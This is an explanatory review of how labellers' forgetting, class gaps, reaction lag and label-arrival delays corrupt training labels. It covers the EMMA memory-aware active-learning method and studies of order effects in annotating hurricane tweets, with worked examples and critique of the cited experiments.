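# How Forgetting and Late Responses by Human Labellers Corrupt Training Labels

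## Labels, query budgets and four kinds of delay

Many machine-learning systems learn from examples that people have labelled, and some of those labels are wrong because the person answered late or from a faded memory. For example, a phone might record its owner's movements all day and, in the evening, display the question "What were you doing at 8:10 this morning?" The owner remembers walking to the station and taps "walking", but was already on the bus at 8:10. The answer goes into the data from which the phone learns to recognise walking, and nothing marks it as a guess. In *Memory-Aware Active Learning in Mobile Sensing Systems*, Esna Ashari, Chaytor and colleagues illustrate their system with almost the same prompt. They criticise earlier work for assuming either that people remember everything or that they answer at once.

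### Choosing what to ask

In supervised training, a program called a model receives items with their labels and adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions agree with those labels. It then predicts labels for new items. Because the labels are the model's only source of information about the correct answers, it learns from a false label just as readily as from a true one. The person who supplies the labels is the labeller. Technical papers also use the term "annotator", or "oracle" for an idealised or simulated labeller.

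Labelling can take a lot of time. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, reports that marking up one minute of speech word by word can take ten minutes, and marking its individual sounds nearly seven hours. Active learning is meant to reduce the number of labels needed by letting the algorithm choose which items a person labels. The algorithm trains a model on a few labelled items, scores all the unlabelled items for how useful their labels would be, sends the best one to the labeller, adds the answer to the training set and trains again. In Settles's toy example with 400 points from two categories, a model trained on 30 randomly picked labels reached an accuracy of 0.7, while one trained on 30 labels picked by the algorithm reached 0.9. On a real task, telling baseball posts from hockey posts, the accuracies after 30 labels were 0.73 with random picks and 0.81 with the algorithm's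 picks.

The loop stops when the query budget, usually written B, runs out. *Diversity-Based Active Learning* (2026) defines the budget as a cap on the total number of labels the algorithm may request. Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, define it as a limit on total cost, so a hard question can use up more of the budget than an easy one. On a phone, the limit depends mostly on the owner's patience. Esna Ashari and Ghasemzadeh (2019), in *Mindful Active Learning*, tried budgets between 5 and 200 labels, and with only 5 labels, a single wrong answer makes a fifth of them wrong.

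To score the unlabelled items, the algorithm needs some measure of how informative a label would be. The most common is entropy, which measures how unsure the model is:

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability the model gives to category j, and the sum runs over all categories. Suppose the model gives one stretch of data a probability of 0.5 for walking, 0.25 for cycling and 0.25 for riding a bus. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three categories. A second stretch, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, has an entropy of about 0.57 bits, so the algorithm requests a label for the first stretch.

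Entropy measures the model's uncertainty, not the labeller's. The stretch with 1.5 bits may come from a moment that the owner has entirely forgotten. Traditional active learning does not account for this problem because, in Herde and colleagues' formal description, it sets the probability of a correct answer to 1 for every item at every time. High-entropy questions may also be the ones people get wrong. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) notes that hard or ambiguous items attract more wrong labels. Items that confuse a model will often confuse a person too.

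[Correction to the paragraph above: delete the stray words "*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* — no:", a drafting slip of mine. The sentence begins with the title that follows them.]

### Four delays

Researchers use the word "delay" for at least four different things, and each does its own kind of damage.

Recall delay is the time between an event and the labeller's answer about it. If the phone's owner answers the 8:10 a.m. question at 6:10 p.m., the recall delay is ten hours. The owner may name the wrong activity, or name the right one but give the wrong start time. Recall delay does harm only when the evidence is no longer available. It does not affect a radiologist who labels a stored X-ray three weeks after the scan, because the image has not changed.

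Class gap is the number of items since the labeller last saw one of the same category. Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, study people who sort social-media posts during hurricanes into categories such as damaged infrastructure, rescue efforts and affected individuals. The post is on the screen, so the labeller doesn't have to remember an event, but their memory of a category fades when they haven't seen it for a while. After many posts about broken power lines, they may give a post about an injured family the same label as the earlier posts. Pandey and colleagues call this a slip, an error by someone who knows the category, and use "mistake" for an error by someone who has not learned it.

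Reaction lag is the few seconds between an event and a labeller's running response to it. *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations* (Khorram, McInnis and Mower Provost, 2019) uses recordings that people rate continuously, for instance for how calm or excited a speaker is. The rater needs time to hear a change, make sense of it and report it. Khorram and colleagues cite an earlier team that got its best results by shifting the excitement ratings by four seconds. One of their own datasets has 25 ratings a second, so a four-second lag would put each rating 100 places too late, and even an accurate rating would be matched to the wrong sound. The same problem arises when a person trains a software agent by calling its actions good or bad as it acts. The experiments in *DQN-TAMER* (2018) showed that such feedback could make learning worse if the agent treated it as immediate.

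Arrival delay is the time before a label reaches the learning algorithm, whether or not the label is correct. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of doctors who need several weeks of tests to tell whether surgical patients are recovering or developing complications. Those labels may be accurate, but new patients keep arriving in the meantime, and they may not resemble the old ones. When Csaba and colleagues delayed labels by 100 steps on CLOC, an image dataset whose contents change over time, accuracy fell from 20.2% to 11.7%. About half of that loss came from the first ten steps of delay.

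One answer can have more than one of these delays. If the phone's owner ignores the prompt until the next day, recall delay and arrival delay both grow, but only recall delay makes the answer more likely to be false.

### Late and right, prompt and wrong

Labels recorded hours later can be more complete than labels recorded on the spot. In *A Matter of Annotation*, Hoelzemann and Van Laerhoven (2023) had 11 people label their own days in several ways at once. Participants pressed a button on a smartwatch when an activity began and ended, started and stopped a phone app, and wrote a diary in the evening, about two hours after the recording ended. In the first week, about 41% of the button labels and 43% of the app labels were missing or incomplete, compared with 4% of the diary labels. People forgot to press the button or pressed it only at the start, and some would not use the app because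 they worried about privacy.

The diary, which participants filled in late, gave much more complete labels than the other methods, but less exact ones. Participants mostly judged the length of an activity correctly but rounded its start and end to the nearest five or ten minutes. Hoelzemann and Van Laerhoven trained models on the labels of six participants and scored them with F1, which penalises both missed and false detections. In the first week, the diary models averaged 83.0 out of 100, the app models 85.5 and the button models 90.4, even though the diary supplied far more labelled data.

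The study is small, and six of its 11 participants were signal-processing researchers. Pressing a button at noon may well help a person remember in the evening what happened at noon. Nobody filmed the participants, so the scores probably reflect how learnable each set of labels was more than how accurate it was. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with any simple rule that later labels deserve less trust. Nor does a short delay guarantee a correct label, since the hurricane labeller had read the post only seconds before mislabelling it.

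### A formula for fading memory

Anyone who wants to discount a late answer needs a rule that connects time with memory. The usual choice is

R = exp(−t/s)

R is retention, the probability that the labeller still remembers the correct label. t is the time since the event, and s is memory strength, a time constant. The larger s is, the more slowly retention falls. The last column of the table shows the s at which the ten-hour delay in the phone example would produce each value.

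| t/s | R | Memory strength if t is ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 100 hours |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 20 hours |
| 1 | 0.37 | 10 hours |
| 2 | 0.14 | 5 hours |

The formula simplifies the forgetting curve that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus drew in the 1880s from experiments on himself. In *Two components of long-term memory*, Woźniak, Gorzelańczyk and Murakowski separate the chance of recalling something now from the rate at which that chance declines. They assume an exponential decline and present the resulting formula as convenient. Esna Ashari and colleagues apply it to activity labels and give each user a single value of s, which assumes that a user forgets a dull bus ride at the same rate as a fall down the stairs.

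Esna Ashari and colleagues measure the delay only up to the moment the phone issues the question, so an owner who leaves the prompt unread for three hours has forgotten more than R accounts for. The chance of a correct label can also be higher than R, because an owner who has forgotten may guess correctly. With six activities to choose from and R at 0.37, an owner who picks one at random whenever memory fails would be right about 47% of the time. An owner who can answer "I don't know" would instead leave a gap in the data, which does less harm than a false label.

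### Random and systematic noise

Wrong labels in training data are called label noise. The noise is random if the errors occur by chance and systematic if they consistently go in one direction. Suppose the phone's owner makes 1,000 short trips, half on foot and half by bicycle. If the owner mislabels one trip in five at random, most of the trips with a pedalling motion are still labelled "cycling", and a model can learn the right rule. If the owner always remembers the shortest bicycle rides as walks, the model learns that short rides are walks, and another thousand trips labelled by the same person would reinforce the error.

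*Label Noise* (2024) formalizes the first case. Under symmetric noise, where every item has the same chance of a wrong label whatever its category, the rule with the fewest errors on the noisy labels also has the fewest on the clean ones. A learner can therefore ignore the noise and still find the right rule, as long as the correct label remains the most likely one for each item. But this result depends on having a lot of data, and a phone that may ask only twenty questions cannot rely on chance errors cancelling out.

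Systematic noise can depend on the category, the individual item or both, even without any delay. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is easier to mislabel than a clear one. Delays can add other patterns. Reaction lag moves every label later. Long class gaps mainly affect rare categories, because labellers see common ones often. Hoelzemann and Van Laerhoven suspect that people forget spontaneous activities such as sitting or taking a bus more easily than yoga or horse riding. If they are right, the noise from recall delay is not purely random, because it affects some categories more than others. Arrival delay by itself adds no wrong labels.

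### Five views and three questions

Five lines of research address these problems from different starting points, with little direct debate between them. Some researchers argue that an algorithm with a small query budget should ask about events that the labeller probably still remembers. Others trace errors to the order in which items appear and would rearrange the queue. Researchers who work with running responses assume the judgement is sound and try to move it back to the moment it was about. Those who study delayed feedback start from the possibility that a later answer is as good as an early one, or better if the labeller has learned more in the meantime. Researchers who study label noise statistically accept that labellers are unreliable and look for training methods that correct for their errors.

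The sources disagree on three questions. The first is whether real labelling errors follow a forgetting curve. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, reproduced the curve in the laboratory with one subject, who spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists, but recalling what one did at 8:10 is a rather different task. The second is whether timing alone can reveal how reliable a labeller is when there are no correct answers to check against. The third is whether any of these findings apply to models trained on preference labels, which are people's judgements of which of two outputs or behaviours is better. Labellers making these judgements often have both outputs in view, and there may be no correct answer to forget.

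## The view that queries should follow what the labeller still remembers

An algorithm that can ask its user only a few questions wastes some of them if it asks about things the user has forgotten. Esna Ashari and Ghasemzadeh built a method around this observation in 2019 and called it mindful active learning. They published a longer journal version with Naomi Chaytor and Diane Cook in 2022. Both versions deal with people whose phones or wearable sensors record their movements all day and who later label some of the recordings from memory. An algorithm called EMMA (Entropy-Memory Maximization) picks which recordings they label.

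### Entropy multiplied by retention

EMMA gives every unlabelled stretch of sensor data a score:

score = H × exp(−Δt/s)

H is the entropy of the model's prediction, Δt is the time between the event and the question, and s is the user's memory strength. The first factor is large when the model is unsure, and the second is large when the user probably still remembers. The formal task is to find the set of questions with the highest total score:

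maximise Σ aᵢ Hᵢ exp(−Δtᵢ/s), subject to Σ aᵢ ≤ B, with each aᵢ equal to 0 or 1

Here aᵢ is 1 if the algorithm asks about item i and 0 if it doesn't, so the constraint limits it to B questions.

Suppose the phone asks its question at 10 p.m., the owner's memory strength is half a day, and there are three stretches of data to choose from.

| Time of event | Delay (days) | Entropy | Retention | Score |
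|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:36 p.m. | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 2:48 p.m. | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 7:36 a.m. | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

EMMA asks about the afternoon, which ranks second on both memory and entropy. Using memory alone would select the evening, and using entropy alone would select the morning.

The choice depends heavily on s, the owner's memory strength. If s were two days, the morning item would score highest, at 0.74. If s were a tenth of a day, the evening item would score highest, at 0.18 against 0.04 for the afternoon item. EMMA therefore behaves like ordinary entropy-based selection for a user with a strong memory, and mostly selects the latest events for a user with a weak one. An item's score halves with every delay of about 0.69 × s. When s is half a day, that is a little over eight hours, so an item eight hours older than another needs about twice the entropy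 to score the same. EMMA takes s as an input, which leaves open whether anyone could measure it for a real user.

Multiplying the two factors is a modelling choice. Esna Ashari and colleagues say they had no data on how informativeness and reliability are related, so they assumed the two are independent and weighted them equally. If the stretches that confuse the model also tend to confuse the owner, the product overrates the items with the highest entropy.

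### The greedy loop

EMMA follows the usual active-learning loop but always queries the item with the highest score. It starts with two labelled items, each from a different activity, which is just enough to train a rough first model, and retrains the model after every answer.

After the owner labels one bus ride, retraining makes the model's predictions about similar rides more certain. This lowers their entropies, so the next question will probably be about something else. Computer scientists call this procedure greedy because it takes the best item at each step without planning ahead.

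Esna Ashari and Ghasemzadeh state two theorems. The first is that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The second is that the greedy loop always reaches at least half of the best possible total. They omit both proofs "for brevity" and say only that the first starts from the knapsack problem, which involves filling a bag of limited capacity with objects of different weights and values. The journal version contains neither theorem.

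As written, the problem is easy. If the entropies stay fixed, the best set is the B items with the highest scores, because swapping any of them for an item outside the set can't raise the total. The knapsack problem is hard because a heavy object can take the place of several light ones, but in EMMA every question uses exactly one unit of the budget.

The formula leaves out retraining, which is the real difficulty. The value of the second question depends on the answer to the first, so a perfect planner would have to consider whole sequences of questions. With 240 items and a budget of three questions, there are about 13.7 million sequences, while the greedy loop computes only about 700 scores. That is a good practical reason to use the loop, but neither version of the paper proves how close it comes to the best sequence.

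### Asking several questions at once

The journal version adds two variants that choose several questions before retraining. EMMA-M takes the items with the highest scores, but these may all be nearly the same, such as five consecutive stretches of one bus ride. EMMA-C first groups similar unlabelled items with k-means clustering, then takes the item with the highest score from each group.

Esna Ashari and colleagues tested both variants on three datasets with a budget of 60 and batches of 5, 10 and 20 questions. EMMA-C was more accurate than EMMA-M by 2.6, 8.8 and 22.0 percentage points on the three datasets. The original one-at-a-time version was still the most accurate on average, but it led EMMA-C by only 1.4, 7.7 and 3.3 points.

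The researchers present batches mainly as a way to save computing time. On the dataset where EMMA-C helped most, it saved 5.3 seconds per run, which hardly matters if people take minutes or hours to reply. A phone's owner would probably benefit more from being able to answer ten questions in one sitting, without waiting for the phone to retrain after each one.

EMMA-C also weakens the principle behind the method. It asks one question per group even if everything in the group happened early in the morning and the user has forgotten it all. It still beat EMMA-M, which suggests that variety among the questions can matter as much as how well the user remembers the answers.

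### Testing with simulated labellers

The experiments used three public datasets of wearable-sensor recordings. HART contains smartphone data from 30 people who walked, climbed and descended stairs, sat, stood and lay down. The researchers took leg-sensor data from DAS for eight people and ten activities, including rowing and jumping. AReM covers six activities performed by one person.

These experiments used a simulated labeller. The researchers took datasets that already had correct labels and assigned every item an invented delay. When EMMA queried an item, the simulated labeller gave the correct label with probability R, the retention at that delay, and otherwise gave a random incorrect label. The researchers set s so that retention ranged from 10% for the oldest items to 99% for the newest with the weakest memory, and from 70% to 99% with the strongest. They ran each experiment 30 times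 and averaged the results.

They compared EMMA with four alternatives. Two used the same forgetful labeller, one selecting items by entropy alone and the other by retention alone. The third, an upper bound, selected items by entropy with a labeller who never forgot, and the fourth, a lower bound, selected them at random with a labeller who had a weak memory. In every case, they trained a support vector machine, which separates categories by drawing boundaries between them.

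With weak memories and small budgets, EMMA was on average 13.5% more accurate than selection by entropy alone and 14% more accurate than selection by retention alone. The abstract gives the 13.5% as a general average, but the results section ties it to those favourable conditions. The conclusion gives 16% without explaining the difference. With strong memories, EMMA and entropy-based selection were almost equally accurate, and both were close to the upper bound. The formula predicts this, since retention hardly varies between items if the user remembers nearly everything.

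EMMA's advantage also depended on how often the activity changed. In HART, activities change often, so there is usually something both recent and informative to ask about, and EMMA beat entropy-based selection. In AReM, each activity lasts longer, and the two performed about equally well. Selection by retention alone did badly on AReM because its queries were repeatedly about the same long activity. On HART, it slightly outperformed EMMA at larger budgets, so adding entropy to the score doesn't always help.

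Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. On AReM with 120 questions, the strongest memory gave an F1 score of 0.60, while the second-strongest gave 0.68. A better memory should not make the labels worse, so gaps of a few points on this dataset are weak evidence of a real difference.

A more basic limitation is that the simulated labellers forget according to the same formula, with the same value of s, that EMMA uses to choose its questions. EMMA can therefore calculate exactly how likely each answer is to be correct, which no phone could do for a real owner. The experiments show how much a memory-aware algorithm can gain if its model of forgetting is correct, but they provide no evidence that the model is correct.

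### When a larger budget lowers accuracy

The most surprising result concerns the weakest memory on HART. Accuracy rose from 44% with five questions to 63% with 60, then fell to 52.5% with 200. The F1 scores that Esna Ashari and colleagues report, here on a scale from 0 to 1, show the same pattern:

| Dataset and retention range | B = 5 | B = 20 | B = 60 | B = 120 | B = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
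| HART, 10–99% | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| HART, 30–99% | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| HART, 70–99% | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| DAS, 10–99% | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| AReM, 10–99% | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The researchers attribute the decline to the growing number of incorrect labels. Each HART participant has about 240 training items, so a budget of 200 covers more than four-fifths of them. Suppose the delays are evenly spread and the algorithm queries the most recent items first. With retention falling from 99% to 10%, about 75% of the first 60 answers would be correct but only about 31% of the next 140, so fewer than half of all 200 labels would be correct. EMMA doesn't follow this order exactly, because it also uses entropy to choose items, but it can't avoid the forgotten items once few others are left.

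This also helps explain why the decline appears only on HART. AReM has about 2,000 training items from its single participant, so 200 questions cover only a tenth of them, and EMMA can avoid asking about most of the forgotten ones. DAS also has larger pools than HART.

The number of measurements per item may matter too. HART has 561 per item, compared with ten in DAS and six in AReM. When there are more measurements per item than labelled items, a support vector machine can usually draw boundaries that fit every label, including the wrong ones. With only six or ten measurements, it cannot fit all the conflicting labels, which limits the influence of each error. Esna Ashari and colleagues did not test this explanation, but could have by repeating the HART experiment with fewer measurements.

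EMMA has no rule for stopping when further questions would do harm. Entropy and retention are never negative, so an additional question can never lower the total its formula computes. The constraint allows fewer than B questions, but the loop always asks all B. A rule that could stop early would need to count the damage from a wrong answer. For example, if a correct label for some item improves the model by g and a wrong one harms it by h, the expected benefit of asking is R × g − (1 − R) × h, which is positive only if R is greater than h/(g + h). If g and h are equal, the phone should not ask about anything its owner has less than an even chance of remembering.

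A designer therefore shouldn't assume that users willing to answer 200 questions should be asked 200. But the peak at 60 isn't a general rule, since DAS and AReM show no such peak. Training methods that correct for unreliable labels, which EMMA does not use, might also reduce the harm.

### Problems with the memory model

In their abstract, Esna Ashari and Ghasemzadeh mention the lag between a query and the user's response, but their formula omits it and their experiments assume the user replies at once. The journal version acknowledges the problem and proposes adding the response time to Δt and recomputing the choice of questions.

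This fix would have a limited effect, because adding the same wait to every item multiplies all the scores by the same factor: exp(−(Δt + w)/s) = exp(−Δt/s) × exp(−w/s). If the owner in the example replied three hours late, the three scores would fall from 0.41, 0.44 and 0.30 to 0.32, 0.34 and 0.23, and EMMA would still choose the afternoon. The answer would be less trustworthy, since retention for that item would drop from 0.55 to 0.43. The choice would change only if some questions had to wait longer than others, if something better to ask about happened during those three hours, or if people do not forget exponentially.

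The simulated labeller also does worse than random guessing when its memory is weakest. On HART at R = 0.10, it gives the correct label 10% of the time, whereas picking one of the six activities at random would be right about 17% of the time. The other 90% is divided among the five wrong activities, so each of them comes up more often than the correct one. A real user who remembered the activity 10% of the time and guessed the rest of the time would be right about 25% of the time. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate the harm from old questions for the weakest memory, and so the benefit of avoiding them. This can't fully explain the decline on HART, however, because accuracy also fell when retention never dropped below 30%.

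The score has a related flaw, which is easiest to see with two categories. Suppose the model only has to tell walking from cycling, and the labeller is right with probability R. At R = 0.5, the answers are no better than coin flips, yet EMMA still gives the item half of its full score. In the three-item example, retention for the afternoon item is 0.55. With only these two categories, EMMA would choose that item even though the labeller's answer would be right just 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The evening item, with its much lower entropy, would be a far better choice.

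If two categories are equally likely, a label that is right with probability R provides 1 − H(R) bits of information, where H(R) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities R and 1 − R. A label that is always right provides one bit, one that is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits, and one that is right 75% of the time provides only 0.19. The information an answer provides therefore falls much faster than retention does. EMMA's score falls only in proportion to retention, so it is too high for half-forgotten events. An algorithm that properly followed the user's memory would favour recent events even more strongly than EMMA does.

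### Evidence from people

Esna Ashari and colleagues planned to measure users' memories in later studies, and the 2019 paper mentions patients with cognitive impairments in particular. No published study appears to have tested EMMA with people who answer from memory, but several have examined parts of the problem with real users.

In *Is Querying Users Acceptable for Human Activity Recognition Based on Active Learning?*, Presotto, Civitarese and Bettini sent questions to 30 volunteers as they moved around a university campus. A researcher watched the volunteers through a chest camera and decided when to ask, though the volunteers believed that a smartwatch and phone were recognising their activities. Each question offered two activities and "other", and the volunteers could reply by touch or by voice. Some questions arrived during an activity and others just after it had ended.

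Volunteers who got the question just after an activity found it less annoying, but they took longer to reply and made more mistakes. This supports the general claim that people answer less reliably about the past than about the present, but it is poor support for EMMA's formula. With a memory strength of half a day, retention under the formula is above 99.9% after 30 seconds, so the forgetting it describes could not produce a noticeable number of errors. Presotto and colleagues suggest that the volunteers had to think harder about which activity the question meant. Someone who has just got off a bicycle and is standing beside it may well answer "standing" without having forgotten the ride.

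Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence in *Towards Wearable Opportunistic Crowdsensing for Open-Vocabulary Activity Data Collection*. They built Pebbl, an app that listens for a sound such as a closing door or running water and then reminds the user to do a small task, such as a short exercise. In a laboratory session of about two hours, 21 participants repeatedly triggered these reminders, and a screen showed randomly chosen instructions to do the task or skip it. Afterwards, the participants tried to remember how often they had done each task.

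Their accuracy was 70% overall, where 100% would mean that every count was right. It was 77% for tasks they had carried out and 62% for tasks they had skipped. It dropped to 52% when they had to say how many they had done in each part of the session. The records they made in the app at the time captured 97% of events correctly. Wang and colleagues caution that this last figure comes from a tightly controlled setting, where the app prompted participants at the right moment and they had been told to respond.

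These are large errors for healthy adults between 21 and 31 to make after less than two hours. But counting near-identical tasks is harder than naming the activity one was doing at a given time, so the percentages are not estimates of R. The drop to 52% may be more informative, because participants often knew roughly what they had done but not when. A question like "What were you doing at 8:10?" depends on memory for time, which EMMA's single number for retention doesn't distinguish from memory for the activity itself.

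Le, Choube and colleagues (2025) give everyday examples of such errors in *A Multi-Agent LLM Network for Suggesting and Correcting Human Activity*. Eleven participants labelled their activities from the previous day using an app that displayed their sensor data and their own brief reports. They still misplaced the beginning and end of activities, left out short ones and forgot some that overlapped with others. One participant reported riding a train from 12:30 to 1 p.m., although the step counter data suggested a walk from 12:47 to 12:55.

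If asked what they were doing at 12:50, 12:51 and 12:52, this participant would probably have given the same wrong answer each time, "riding the train". EMMA's simulated labeller would instead have picked a wrong activity at random each time, perhaps lying down, then climbing stairs. Real errors are systematic, so a model can't average them out as easily as random ones. They also cluster around changes of activity. Those moments may also be hard for the model to classify, in which case EMMA's assumption that entropy and reliability are independent would be false.

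### Helping people remember, or not asking them to

The participants in that study had help in remembering, but EMMA's formula makes retention depend only on the user and the delay. In the second week of Hoelzemann and Van Laerhoven's study, participants labelled their day while looking at a graph of their own movement data. These labels agreed better with those from the watch button and the phone app than the unaided diary labels did. If a graph or a map can bring back a memory, a phone could ask about an old but informative event and show the owner some evidence, instead of skipping it.

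Le and colleagues used a system of language models to suggest activities from the sensor data. Its suggestions included 63–75% of the labels that participants had chosen. This is a lenient measure, because the system could suggest up to three activities at a time and was not penalised for wrong ones. But it detected the eight-minute walk that the train passenger had left out.

Another approach is to ask only about the present. *ActivitySeeker*, a phone system by Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), collects movement data in the background and groups similar stretches. When the user's current activity matches an unlabelled group, the phone asks what they are doing and applies the answer to the whole group. An answer given during tomorrow's bus ride can therefore also label today's, without the user having to remember today's ride.

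In a simulation with everyday data from 13 people, this procedure labelled 98.8% of the unlabelled stretches correctly, and the resulting model recognised activities with 93.3% accuracy. Ye and colleagues also had people use the system in daily life, and these users found it much less burdensome than labelling everything by hand.

These results weaken the case for EMMA, which treats an old event as lost once the user has forgotten it. For recurring activities, the system can wait until the user does the same thing again. Waiting won't work for rare events such as a fall, and it is risky if a group mixes two activities, because one answer then mislabels many items.

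*Proximity-Based Active Learning on Streaming Data*, a 2020 paper on recognising when people eat, takes a related approach. It first describes a version in which a person labels past data from memory or from a video, and notes that this requires them to remember past events reliably. It then presents an algorithm that decides, as the data come in, whether to ask for a label. Such an algorithm can't compare all of a day's events before using up its limited number of questions, so it may ask its last one at noon and miss a more informative event at three.

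Labelling in the moment also leaves gaps. In Hoelzemann and Van Laerhoven's study, many button labels were missing. Participants had to start those labels themselves, so a phone that prompted them would probably miss fewer. But people ignore prompts when they are busy, and a late question may then be the only way to get a label. EMMA is most useful when the labeller could not answer at the time and the activity is unlikely to recur soon.

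Later research has done little to develop the method. Ghasemzadeh, one of EMMA's inventors, returned to the problem of choosing questions for people who wear sensors in *Cost-Effective Multitask Active Learning in Wearable Sensor Systems* (Arefeen and Ghasemzadeh, 2025). The algorithm in that paper groups similar items and asks about the most uncertain ones in each group, much as EMMA-C does, but its selection rule contains no term for memory. It improved accuracy by up to 9% with a budget of 2,000 questions, ten times the largest budget in the EMMA experiments. With that many questions, a real user would barely remember many of the events they were asked about, unless the phone sent the questions as the events happened.

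*ORIS* (2024), a method for choosing questions from a continuous stream of data, also simulates a labeller who forgets over time. But the forgetting depends on how long ago the labeller last saw the same category, not on recall delay.

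## The view that errors depend on the order of the items

If labellers forget a category after a long class gap, changing the order of the queue should prevent some of their errors. Pandey, Castillo and Purohit (2019) proposed reordering for people who sort hurricane tweets in *Modeling Human Annotation Errors to Design Bias-Aware Systems for Social Stream Processing*, and they published a longer version with Valerie Shalin in 2022. Their labellers could choose from four categories: infrastructure damage, rescue efforts, affected individuals, and posts that were irrelevant or impossible to judge.

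### Slips and mistakes

Pandey and colleagues borrow the distinction between slips and mistakes from James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error. A labeller who knows the categories can still slip, either because one category has appeared so often that it comes to mind too easily or because the right one has been absent for so long that it doesn't come to mind. A labeller makes a mistake when they don't know which category applies, for instance whether a family waiting on a roof belongs under "affected individuals" or "rescue efforts".

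Both errors can put the same wrong label on the same post, but they need different remedies. Someone who hasn't learned a category needs more examples of it, including near misses that show its boundaries, but these do little for someone who knows the category but slips. To prevent slips, Pandey and colleagues recommend ordering the posts so that no category is absent for long or dominates the queue.

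The position of a wrong label in the queue may help to distinguish a mistake from a slip, which can't be done from a single label alone. Mistakes should become rarer as the labeller sees more examples of a category, and slips should become more common after a long gap.

### Three labellers and 800 tweets

In the first experiment, three graduate research assistants labelled 800 tweets about Hurricane Harvey. All three had worked with social-media data for more than six months. The researchers placed between one and four irrelevant tweets after each relevant one to lengthen the class gaps. The labellers could not go back to change an answer. For each tweet, the researchers counted how many of the three chose the correct category and plotted that number against the class gap. All three were most likely to be right when the gap was close to zero, and none was right at the longest gaps.

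But most gaps were shorter than ten posts, so the long-gap end of the plot depends on only a few tweets. Long gaps also occur mainly in rare categories, and if posts in those categories are harder to classify, the plot would look the same even if the labellers forgot nothing. One labeller agreed poorly with the other two. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the other two scored 0.82 with each other but only 0.48 and 0.46 with that labeller. The "correct" categories came from earlier crowd workers, and the researchers kept any post whose label had a confidence score above 65%, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements.

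In the 2019 version of the paper, the researchers wrote that this experiment confirmed an S-shaped error curve, but in the 2022 version they wrote that it confirmed exponential forgetting. Exponential forgetting is fastest at the start, whereas an S-shaped curve rises slowly at first and then more steeply. The experiment had only three labellers and a few long gaps, so it can't show which is right.

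### The crowd study

The second experiment was a better test because the researchers controlled the gaps. Crowd workers saw examples of every category, then labelled a short sequence of tweets for 15 cents. Each sequence contained three target tweets from the rarest category, affected individuals. In the slip schedule, the targets came 4th, 6th and 22nd, so 15 tweets from other categories preceded the last one. (The paper gives the length as 20 tweets, but the printed sequence has 22.) In the mistake schedule, the targets were evenly spaced, at 9th, 13th and 17th. The researchers rotated the three target tweets through the three positions so that one difficult tweet would not distort the results.

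| Schedule | Labellers | Error at first target | Error at second target | Error at third target | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 44 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Mistake | 38 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

In the slip schedule, about 14 of the 44 labellers got the first target wrong, 8 the second and 21 the third. Forgetting would produce this pattern, with the fewest errors after a gap of one post and the most after a gap of 15. The probability of a difference at least this large if position had no effect (the p-value) is 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

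Pandey and colleagues based their p-values on an unusual comparison between errors at the third target and the "union" of errors at the first two, which counts anyone who got either of them wrong. Labellers had two chances to err before the long gap and only one after it, so the increase in the slip schedule is, if anything, stronger evidence than it looks. In the mistake schedule, the same comparison makes learning look stronger than it was. Errors were more common at the third target than at the first, so there is no steady decline. The researchers say they can neither accept nor reject their hypothesis about mistakes.

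The results for the first target are a more serious problem. Labellers on the slip schedule reached it after three other posts and got it wrong 32% of the time, while those on the mistake schedule reached it after eight and got it wrong only 13% of the time. If the class gap caused the errors, the second group should have done worse. The 19-point difference between the groups is also larger than the 16-point rise from the first to the third target in the slip schedule. The experiment is probably too small to separate the effect of the gap from differences between people.

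### Fatigue and expectation

The third target in the slip schedule was also the last post in the session, so the labellers might have been tired. The mistake schedule partly answers this objection, because its third target came 17th and had a lower error rate than the 13th post. Fatigue would therefore have to set in during the last five posts of a task that takes a few minutes, which isn't very plausible.

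Fatigue is harder to rule out in longer projects. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets over about ten weeks. Most of the tweets were in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement between the students, measured with another version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the three also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as labelling on autopilot. But a labeller who slips towards whichever category comes to mind most easily would also produce long runs, so we can't use these records to separate tiredness from the effect of order.

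Expectation is a more serious alternative explanation. After 15 posts that aren't about an affected individual, a labeller might reasonably guess that the next one won't be either. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people overlook things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching for a target missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half the trials and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them.

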